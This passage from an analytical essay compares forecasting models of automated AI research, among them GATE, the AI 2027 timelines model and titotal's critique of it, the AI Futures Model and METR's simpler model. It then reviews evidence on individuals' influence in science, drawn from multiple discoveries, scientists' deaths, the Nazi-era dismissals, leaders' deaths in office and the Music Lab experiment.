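If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, effort has to grow by 20% a year to keep A growing by 10%. With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps rising, but ever more slowly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to sustain their progress. They cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

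Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Each improvement speeds up the next if the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, but progress slows down if it is less than 1, even though AI does all the work. The table sets λ to 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

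| | λ/β = 1.25 (β = 0.8) | λ/β = 1 (β = 1) | λ/β = 0.8 (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so something the equation leaves out, such as a limit on algorithmic efficiency, would have to prevent it. How quickly research accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the ratio of λ to β is still 1.25, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the one before, compared with 13% in the table.

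Past data give a rough estimate of λ/β, because this ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R when progress is steady. Tadepalli estimates that each year algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these two factors gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Other studies that Tadepalli lists have central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include values above and below 1, so past data don't show whether automated research would accelerate.

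### Bottlenecks

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the number of AI researchers times the square root of the compute available for experiments. If compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by only 41%. The ratio in the first column of the table then falls from 1.25 to 0.625, and progress fades. Progress would accelerate only if the exponent on AI researchers were above 0.8, rather than the 0.5 assumed here.

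Nobody knows the true exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but not how much a company could achieve by running fewer experiments and choosing them more carefully. A study that tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute was inconclusive.

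Work that only people can do is another possible bottleneck. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. If only the work per chip improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, while a larger share of tasks alone would spread a fixed number of chips over more work.

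Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both margins improved fast enough for lasting acceleration in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, since the input ranges only span the published evidence. Work per chip was the weaker of the two margins in 80% of the simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments.

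AI may also speed up research only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of its previous level, and further improvements to it cannot bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary speedups growth spurts, and think they are likely because AI is better at some kinds of research than others.

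### GATE and its ideal investor

The calculations so far hold the number of chips fixed, but companies buy more chips when they expect AI to become more useful. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this investment together with the rest of the economy, in three modules:

- The AI development module converts spending on chips, data centres and research into effective compute.
- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the amount of AI labour available for each.
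- The macroeconomic module combines AI, human labour and capital to calculate output. Part of that output pays for more AI, which starts the cycle again.

In GATE, a single imaginary planner controls the whole economy, so companies and governments do not make their own decisions. The planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this approach because modelling real markets would have required arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

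Suppose that $1 spent on chips today produces $3 of extra consumption in ten years, and that the planner discounts future benefits by 5% a year. The benefit is worth 3/1.05¹⁰ = $1.84 today, so the planner invests. A company that could keep only half of the benefit would value it at $0.92, less than the $1 cost, and would not invest. One of GATE's optional add-ons represents this by making the planner ignore part of the benefits of research. The planner knows the future in the basic version, but another add-on makes it uncertain how much compute automation will require. If there were an even chance that the chips would produce nothing, the expected benefit would again be $0.92.

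In GATE, investment responds to expected benefits, so the model avoids part of the Lucas critique. But it calculates how much investment would be best under its assumptions, and companies may invest a very different amount. They may spend more than that if they fear losing to a rival, or less if they cannot borrow. If actual spending were lower than in GATE, a forecaster couldn't tell from that alone whether investors doubted the technology or expected others to capture the profits.

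Users of *GATE* also have to choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce permanently. The model has no setting in between, although much of labour policy deals with intermediate cases.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with a model of when AI would become a superhuman coder, meaning one that programs as well as a leading company's best engineers, but much faster and in many copies. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and its code in detail. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the model's structure had little support from theory or data.

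The main target of criticism was a curve that one of the model's two methods used to extend METR's time horizons. Each forecaster gave this curve a probability of about 40%. The horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

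Under this curve, an AI with a 15-minute horizon needs 28 months to reach tasks that take a person a month (167 hours). An AI that starts with a 15-nanosecond horizon, which is 60 billion times shorter, needs 45 months. titotal reports that when a Reddit user ran the code with the 15-nanosecond horizon, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

The AI Futures Project expects some acceleration because it thinks that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and that the horizon should then become infinite. This may be right, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last or that the acceleration has already begun.

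titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3–30%. In the second method, the published description included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The simulation didn't use that curve. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and these differed considerably from the fitted ones.

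titotal then drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data. They gave dates for superhuman coding that ranged from less than a year away to never. This is the most damaging part of the critique, because correcting the code wouldn't help a forecaster choose between the curves.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, checked the critique for errors before titotal published it and agreed with some of it. Lifland withdrew one argument for the curve and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. An updated version of the model, released shortly before the critique, treated the 10% figure as uncertain and pushed Lifland's dates back by about two years, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

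Others disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply, accepted the criticism of the curve. Its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

### The AI Futures Model

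In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier work with the *AI Futures Model*, which divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, it matches the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

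Whether the third stage accelerates depends on two opposing effects, as with λ and β. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, while new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings and no help from extra compute or better coding, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings would get shorter.

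The new model moved the median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone, partly because the old model had mishandled diminishing returns. That model had algorithms improving twice as fast forever if AI doubled the speed of research work. In the ideas production function, a single doubling of effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, because ideas get harder to find as A rises. Growth then falls back to the rate that the growth in effort can support.

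Slower growth in compute and staff, a new limit on experiments, and other revised estimates each added about a year to the forecast. AI Futures Project says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The December model's forecasts then changed too. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

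To date the Automated Coder, the model needs to know how much effective compute it requires. The forecasters estimate this by extending a trend to the level at which they think AI could do all the coding. The December version used only time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added two alternatives:

- Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters extend its growth until AI could replace them.
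- The revenue of the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have.

The weakness of time horizons is that nobody knows how long a horizon full automation requires. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a one-month horizon is enough or a hundred-year horizon is needed. With METR's 131-day doubling time, horizons would take 3.7 years to grow from one to the other. Forecasts also depend on the shape of the trend. In December, replacing accelerating growth in horizons with steady exponential growth made Kokotajlo's date five years later, moving it to 2034.

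All three methods gave similar dates in August, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the parameters for each method and all three use the same projections of compute and staff. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views.

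### Progress as fast as technically feasible

AI Futures Project had previously implied that its forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed none. In the August update, the group clarified that it now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It considers this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

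The forecasts are therefore conditional, and readers who want to know what will happen have to adjust them. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by some date, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent it. If the two are independent, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. But rapid progress may provoke a slowdown. If the chance of a slowdown is 30% in the cases where the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived by that date, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%.

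### A worked example with coding uplift

The August update includes a simpler calculation, which assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of engineers' speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the added speed doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches 20. The added speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

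With a doubling time of 3.5 months it would take 15 months, until November 2027, and with eight months it would take 34, until June 2029. The current uplift is just as uncertain as the doubling time:

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23 months | 33 months | 53 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 21 months |

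The starting values in the table reflect disagreement about how much AI speeds up engineers. An experiment by METR found that AI made engineers only 4–20% faster, although METR thinks the experiment understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, engineers reported an average uplift of 4.

The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the added speed grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually capable model. The earlier figure came from only 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two surveys may not be comparable. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought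 growth was slower.

If engineers always exaggerate the added speed by the same factor, the surveys still give the right doubling time, but the true uplift is lower than reported and full automation comes later. An error in the final threshold matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32 (the median in the full model) adds less than four months when the doubling time is five months.

Even a large gain in coding productivity may speed up research only modestly, because coding is only part of the work. The full model accounts for this by treating research taste and experiments separately from coding.

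### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026, uses eight. Kwa worried that the larger model was too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. One of its parameters, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

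Kwa's central equation is an ideas production function with compute added:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people as when AI does none. The share f rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%.

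In the median simulation, AI does 99% of research tasks by 2032. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. With those values, increasing the automated share from 37.5%, the midpoint for January 2026, to 99% multiplies research output by only 2.4. Over the same six years, compute grows roughly 140-fold, which multiplies research output by about 30. So most of the increase comes from buying more chips, and the model takes that spending as given. If compute stopped growing in 2029, it would multiply research output by about 7 instead of 30.

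The model also cannot sustain an acceleration through software alone. When f is close to 1, the labour term grows in proportion to S^(αv), where v measures how quickly better software leads to automation, so a sustained acceleration would require αv/β to exceed 1. This ratio is about 0.1 at the midpoints of Kwa's ranges and at most 0.78 with the most favourable values. Kwa chose conservative assumptions to see whether very capable AI would still arrive soon under them.

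From these results, Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This conclusion is too strong because the model includes only one path for compute, with 2.6-fold growth a year until 2029 and slower growth afterwards. Kwa's parameter values also come partly from other forecasters' models, so the similar dates aren't independent confirmation. METR wanted to test the model on pre-2026 data, but AI did too little research then for the test to be useful.

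### What nobody has measured

Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration to three numbers. Their product has to exceed 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms

They set the first number to 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch AI's index. The product therefore exceeds 1 if the second number, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, is more than about 15%.

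To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave no uplift and that the later one gave the fourfold uplift reported in Anthropic's survey, although they consider that figure an overestimate. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold, but they say the gain per point is probably increasing.

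This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year once all stages of training are included. With that figure, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But if the true uplift is only 2, the gain is 4% a point, which falls short of either threshold. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the estimated returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

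AI companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and how many technical advances come from AI. There is no public data on what companies spend running AI for research. The best way to measure the compute bottleneck would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A much cheaper way would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

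Tadepalli considers the growth in efficiency the most important unknown. Published estimates range from a 9% increase a year to more than a threefold increase a year. In the simulations, knowing the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

The estimates differ partly because some improvements work well only in large training runs. A company that stopped buying chips might therefore benefit little from better algorithms, even if its AI researchers discovered many of them. Models that simply multiply algorithmic efficiency by compute leave out this dependence on scale.

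### Where each model puts human decisions

A choice is fixed if the forecaster enters it as an assumption, and optimised if the model calculates the best option.

| Model | Fixed choices | Optimised choices | Omitted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | How people value future consumption; whether displaced workers find other work | Saving; investment in chips, research and other capital | Competition between companies; research outside AI |
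| AI 2027 timelines model | Continued growth in AI capability | No budget decisions | Compute for experiments; politics, which the forecasters considered separately |
| AI Futures Model | Growth in compute and research staff | No budget decisions | Deliberate slowdowns; investment in response to economic growth |
| METR's simpler model | Growth in compute and research staff; people do only the tasks AI can't | No budget decisions | Deliberate slowdowns; investment in response to economic growth |
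| Cunningham and colleagues' calibrated model | Compute and research staff | Companies' mix of research inputs, assumed to minimise cost | Investment from AI revenue, which a larger version includes; politics |
| Tadepalli's model | Compute and research staff | Which tasks people and AI do | Compute for experiments; division of compute between research and training |

These differences affect how a forecaster would estimate the effect of a decision, such as a limit on new data centres. In METR's model, the forecaster has to enter a lower path for compute by hand. In GATE, the planner could respond to the limit by spending more on software research, which would make up for some of the lost compute. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run, partly so that forecasters can study policies that restrict compute.

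None of the models estimates how likely anyone is to impose such a limit. But local opposition has already led developers to cancel data-centre projects, including at least 20 in America in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

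## Experiments and natural experiments on the influence of individuals

Most growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, an assumption that lets forecasters ignore who does the research. But if a few people are irreplaceable, progress may depend on whether they stay in the field.

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe history with one person removed, so the closest evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently, from sudden deaths and dismissals, and from an experiment in which the same market developed eight times.

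### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that such discoveries become more or less inevitable once a society has the knowledge they require.

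In 1961, Robert Merton went further and argued that someone else would eventually have made most discoveries that have only one discoverer, because rivals often abandon their work when they read that another scientist has finished first. Merton still thought great scientists mattered. He found that Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other scientists, so replacing Kelvin would have taken many people. On this view, physicists would have made much the same discoveries without Kelvin, but more slowly.

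Merton had collected 264 multiple discoveries. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared them with a simple model in which 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples. Some apples attract several hands and others none. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, which gives these figures:

| Independent discoverers | Cases Merton collected | Cases in Price's model |
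|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model also estimates how many potential discoveries a list of multiple discoveries leaves out. Several people reach for each of 264 apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368. For any discoverer, the chance that somebody else independently makes the same discovery is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. More than a third of discoverers would therefore have had no replacement, at least for a while.

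Price's model fits well except in the last row, where Merton found far more cases than it predicts. This suggests that some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are easy and attract two discoverers on average, while the other half are remote and attract 0.1. The chance that someone else would make the same discovery is 86% for an easy one but only 10% for a remote one. Easy discoveries would make up more than 99% of any list of multiples, so even a long, accurate list can reveal almost nothing about the remote discoveries, for which individuals matter most.

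### Discoveries nobody else was near

Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, may be a discovery that nobody else was close to making. The closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and others in the 1920s, lacked its central theorems, and nobody seems to have come much closer in the 20 years after that work. Special relativity is a more doubtful case. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had most of the mathematics, but it is unclear how soon someone else would have interpreted it as Einstein did. Scientists noticed that mould could kill bacteria decades before Alexander Fleming did, but neither they nor Fleming turned this into a widely used medicine. A team at Oxford did that more than ten years after Fleming's discovery.

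A long gap before a discovery is weak evidence that nobody else was close. A field can quickly become ready for a discovery, and once Shannon had published his theory, nobody had a reason to keep working towards it. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition is similarly hard to judge because other groups soon adopted the winning method.

An overlooked discovery provides a better test. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but almost nobody noticed. Other botanists rediscovered them in 1900, and genetics developed as a field only after that. Mendel was more than 30 years ahead of everyone else, but genetics would probably have begun at about the same time without him.

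Someone who makes a discovery only slightly before others would have can still have a lasting effect. If each discovery in a field depends on the one before, making one of them a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year, even if what people discover stays the same.

### When a leading scientist dies

Leading scientists tend to have productive collaborators, but this could be only because they choose good people to work with. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied what happened when leading scientists died unexpectedly, to find out whether they make their collaborators more productive.

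The study identified 112 eminent American life scientists, from a group of 10,349, who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still doing research. They had an average of 47 co-authors on medical school faculties. The study matched each co-author with a similar researcher whose own eminent co-author was still alive, and compared how the two researchers' output changed.

The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, this equals the output of two to four average co-authors, on top of the dead scientist's own lost work. Co-authors who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's lost more than others, but those whose dead colleague had been well connected to the main funding agency, the National Institutes of Health, did not. The study concludes that the co-authors lost a source of ideas rather than useful connections.

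A scientist's death can set back collaborators without setting back the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed whole subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some sudden and some after a long illness. They defined each subfield by the content of its papers, and compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar ones that had not.

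After the scientist's death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, with a 95% range from −1% to 11%. These figures leave out the dead scientist's own papers, so they don't show that the subfield produced more than it would have if the scientist had lived.

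The new work differed from what had come before:

| Papers by people who had never worked with the dead scientist | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +9% |
| Papers among the most cited 1% in medicine and biology | +38% |
| Papers in the least cited quarter | −3% |
| Papers that cite earlier work in the subfield | −2% |
| Papers that cite no earlier work in the subfield | +14% |

The two declines are small enough to be due to chance. Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. They rarely overturned existing results, so the subfield's direction changed only modestly.

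These researchers had probably stayed away because they didn't want to compete with a dominant figure. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on a panel that awarded grants, and only three had edited a journal, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Outsiders' papers increased by 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited scientists, but by only 4% in the others. Growth was also weaker where the remaining researchers already shared a narrow set of ideas, although Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

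The study therefore suggests that a leading scientist has more effect on the direction a subfield takes than on the number of papers it produces. But the number of papers is an imperfect measure of progress. If highly cited papers contribute more to knowledge, some subfields may have advanced faster after their leading scientist died.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The economist Fabian Waldinger used this variation to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained.

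*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no evidence that losing colleagues at the same university made scientists less productive, even when the colleagues were excellent. This seems to conflict with *Superstar Extinction*, but that paper studied the loss of co-authors, not department colleagues. An earlier version of Waldinger's paper, with the same title, found that professors' output depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors. The quality of the department mattered mainly to doctoral students, who didn't yet have professional networks elsewhere.

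*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing damage to university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss persisted. Losing 10% of its buildings temporarily lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations.

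This comparison may understate how much equipment matters today, since many fields now depend on far more expensive machines. It also measures the loss to German departments, which was larger than the loss to science as a whole because many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher who leaves one company for a rival can do lasting harm to the first without slowing the field.

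### National leaders and economic growth

Economic growth often changes when a country gets a new leader, but poor growth can also cause a leader to lose power. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. They found 57 suitable cases between 1945 and 2000 and compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after.

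Their test asks whether growth changes by more than usual, in either direction. In a simplified version of their model, the variance of the change in average growth is

2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the ordinary year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points in these countries, and T is five years. θ is how much a leader one standard deviation better adds to annual growth, and ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next.

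If leaders made no difference, θ would be zero and the change would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 6²/5), or 3.8 points. After leaders' deaths, the variance was 31% larger, so the standard deviation was about 4.3 points. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the additional variance implies that θ is about 1.5 points a year, which would make an economy about 16% larger after ten years. If successive leaders tend to be alike, the true effect of leadership is larger, because replacing a leader with a similar one reveals only part of it.

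The average change was −0.1 points, so growth was about as likely to improve as to get worse. A forecast of growth after a leader's death therefore needs a range about 15% wider than usual, but the same central estimate. Leaders can affect growth a great deal without making it much harder to predict, because growth in these countries already varied so much.

The effect came mostly from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points, and was especially strong under autocrats who ruled without political parties. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. These are among the most dramatic cases, and many other leaders' deaths had no visible effect on growth.

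Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies. They suggest that legislatures, parties and other institutions limit what a democratic leader can do. This is plausible, but only about 22 of the deaths occurred in democracies, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Their result also shows that individuals can influence rate as well as direction, since autocrats changed the rate of economic growth. In biomedicine, thousands of researchers can take up a question without anyone's permission, whereas an autocrat can impose a policy on the whole economy and prevent others from trying alternatives.

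### The same songs in eight worlds

Even if no individual is especially important, small differences in early choices could send a field in different directions. To test this properly, a researcher would have to run the same history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this for a small market in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

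The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, who could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in each world.

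Participants who couldn't see download counts chose songs without knowing what others liked, so their choices provided a measure of quality. The unpredictability of each song's success was measured by the average difference in its share of downloads across all pairs of worlds. For example, if a song gets 1% of downloads in one world, 2% in another and 6% in a third, the differences are 1, 4 and 5 percentage points, and the average is 3.3.

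Seeing other people's choices made success both more unequal and less predictable. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose independently. But which songs were popular varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of in random order.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later described a song that ranked 26th in quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Someone who knew every participant's taste could have known that it wasn't among the songs most likely to win, but couldn't have predicted where it would finish.

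A simple model shows how early choices can have such large effects. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After many listeners, a song's share is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If 1,000 listeners instead chose independently at even odds, the standard deviation would be only 1.6 points.

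In the first case, most of the uncertainty disappears early. Once one song leads seven downloads to three, its expected final share is 70%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The model exaggerates social influence, since people in the experiment could also listen to the songs and judge for themselves. But it illustrates why a market that is unpredictable in advance may become fairly predictable once it has begun.

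### A ceiling on prediction

When a forecast of success fails, the forecaster may have lacked information, or the outcome may have depended on chance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate these explanations. They divide the causes of success into skill, meaning every stable characteristic that helps something succeed, and luck. If a forecaster knows everything about skill, the share of the variation in success that they can explain is

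R² = 1 − F

where F is the share of variation that remains among equally skilled competitors. If half the variation comes from luck, R² can't exceed 0.5 however good the model is. The forecaster's typical error is then still √0.5, or 71%, of what it would be if they simply predicted the average for everyone.

The researchers tested how close real forecasts come to such a ceiling by predicting how widely people on Twitter would share a post. They had unusually good data, including how well the same content had done before, but their best model explained less than half of the variation.

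This result alone doesn't prove that a ceiling exists, because someone might build a better model. Martin and colleagues therefore simulated posts spreading through a network similar to Twitter, where they knew everything that affected success. Some simulations allowed much better predictions, but small errors in estimating a post's quality greatly reduced their accuracy. They conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what their model achieved, though this depends on how well the simulation represents Twitter.

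Average outcomes were much easier to predict than individual ones, just as the average choice of many independent researchers is easier to predict than one researcher's choice. An earlier model explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades of shared posts, but its average predictions closely matched average outcomes, with an R² of about 0.98.

Martin and colleagues also distinguish predictions made in advance from what they call "peeking", which uses early results to predict later ones. A film's opening-weekend takings are a good guide to its total, but a studio can't use them to decide what film to make. Extrapolating an AI trend is also peeking, and a company can't learn from it which method to try next.

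### How far the findings apply to AI

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that a few large teams dominate, such as particle physics. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to most biomedical research in this respect. A biologist with a new idea can often test it in an ordinary laboratory, while an outsider with a better way to train the largest models may need hundreds of millions of dollars of computing power. If a leading AI company abandoned a line of research, outsiders would probably find it harder to take over than outsiders in biomedicine did.

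Other large companies could take over more easily. Suppose one company reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. Without the leader, the same progress would arrive more than six months late if the follower has been copying the leader's methods, as rivals did after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The delay would be shorter if the follower could hire the leader's researchers and buy the chips the leader would have used. The observed gap between companies is therefore only a rough guide to how much one of them affects the pace of the field.

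The findings on national leaders suggest that an AI executive's influence depends on who can overrule them. A founder with a majority of the votes can change a company's plans more easily than a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. But even someone with complete control of a company controls only part of the field. If four companies contributed equally to AI progress and acted independently, slowing one of them by 20% would slow overall progress by only 5%. The effect would be larger if the others also slowed down, and smaller if they expanded to make up for it.

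The Music Lab experiment is most relevant to the choice of research methods. AI researchers can see which methods their rivals use, and popular methods attract better software, specialised chips and trained staff. These advantages could reinforce an early lead more strongly than download counts did in the experiment. But researchers can measure how well a method works, while listeners had only their own taste, so quality probably matters more in AI than it did in the experiment. A poor method is unlikely to dominate for long, but early choices could determine which of several good methods becomes dominant.

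The experiment does not show whether such choices affect the speed of progress, because it measured each song's share of downloads, and the shares always add up to 100%. Two methods might produce equally capable systems at about the same time, yet differ in how well people can understand or control those systems. In that case, early choices would have little effect on a capability forecast but a large effect on safety.

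Nobody can yet repeat these studies of deaths with AI companies. Jones and Olken needed 57 deaths to detect a 31% increase in variance, and AI has had only a handful of leading companies, most of them for less than 20 years. Evidence about the influence of particular people in AI therefore has to come mainly from the history of individual decisions, which has no control group.

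## Case histories of decisions that shaped AI

A case history can show that someone had a real choice and trace how the decision affected what others did, but it can't show what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Writers also prefer stories about unpopular decisions that succeeded to stories about the many that failed, so a collection of case histories makes stubbornness look more effective than it is.

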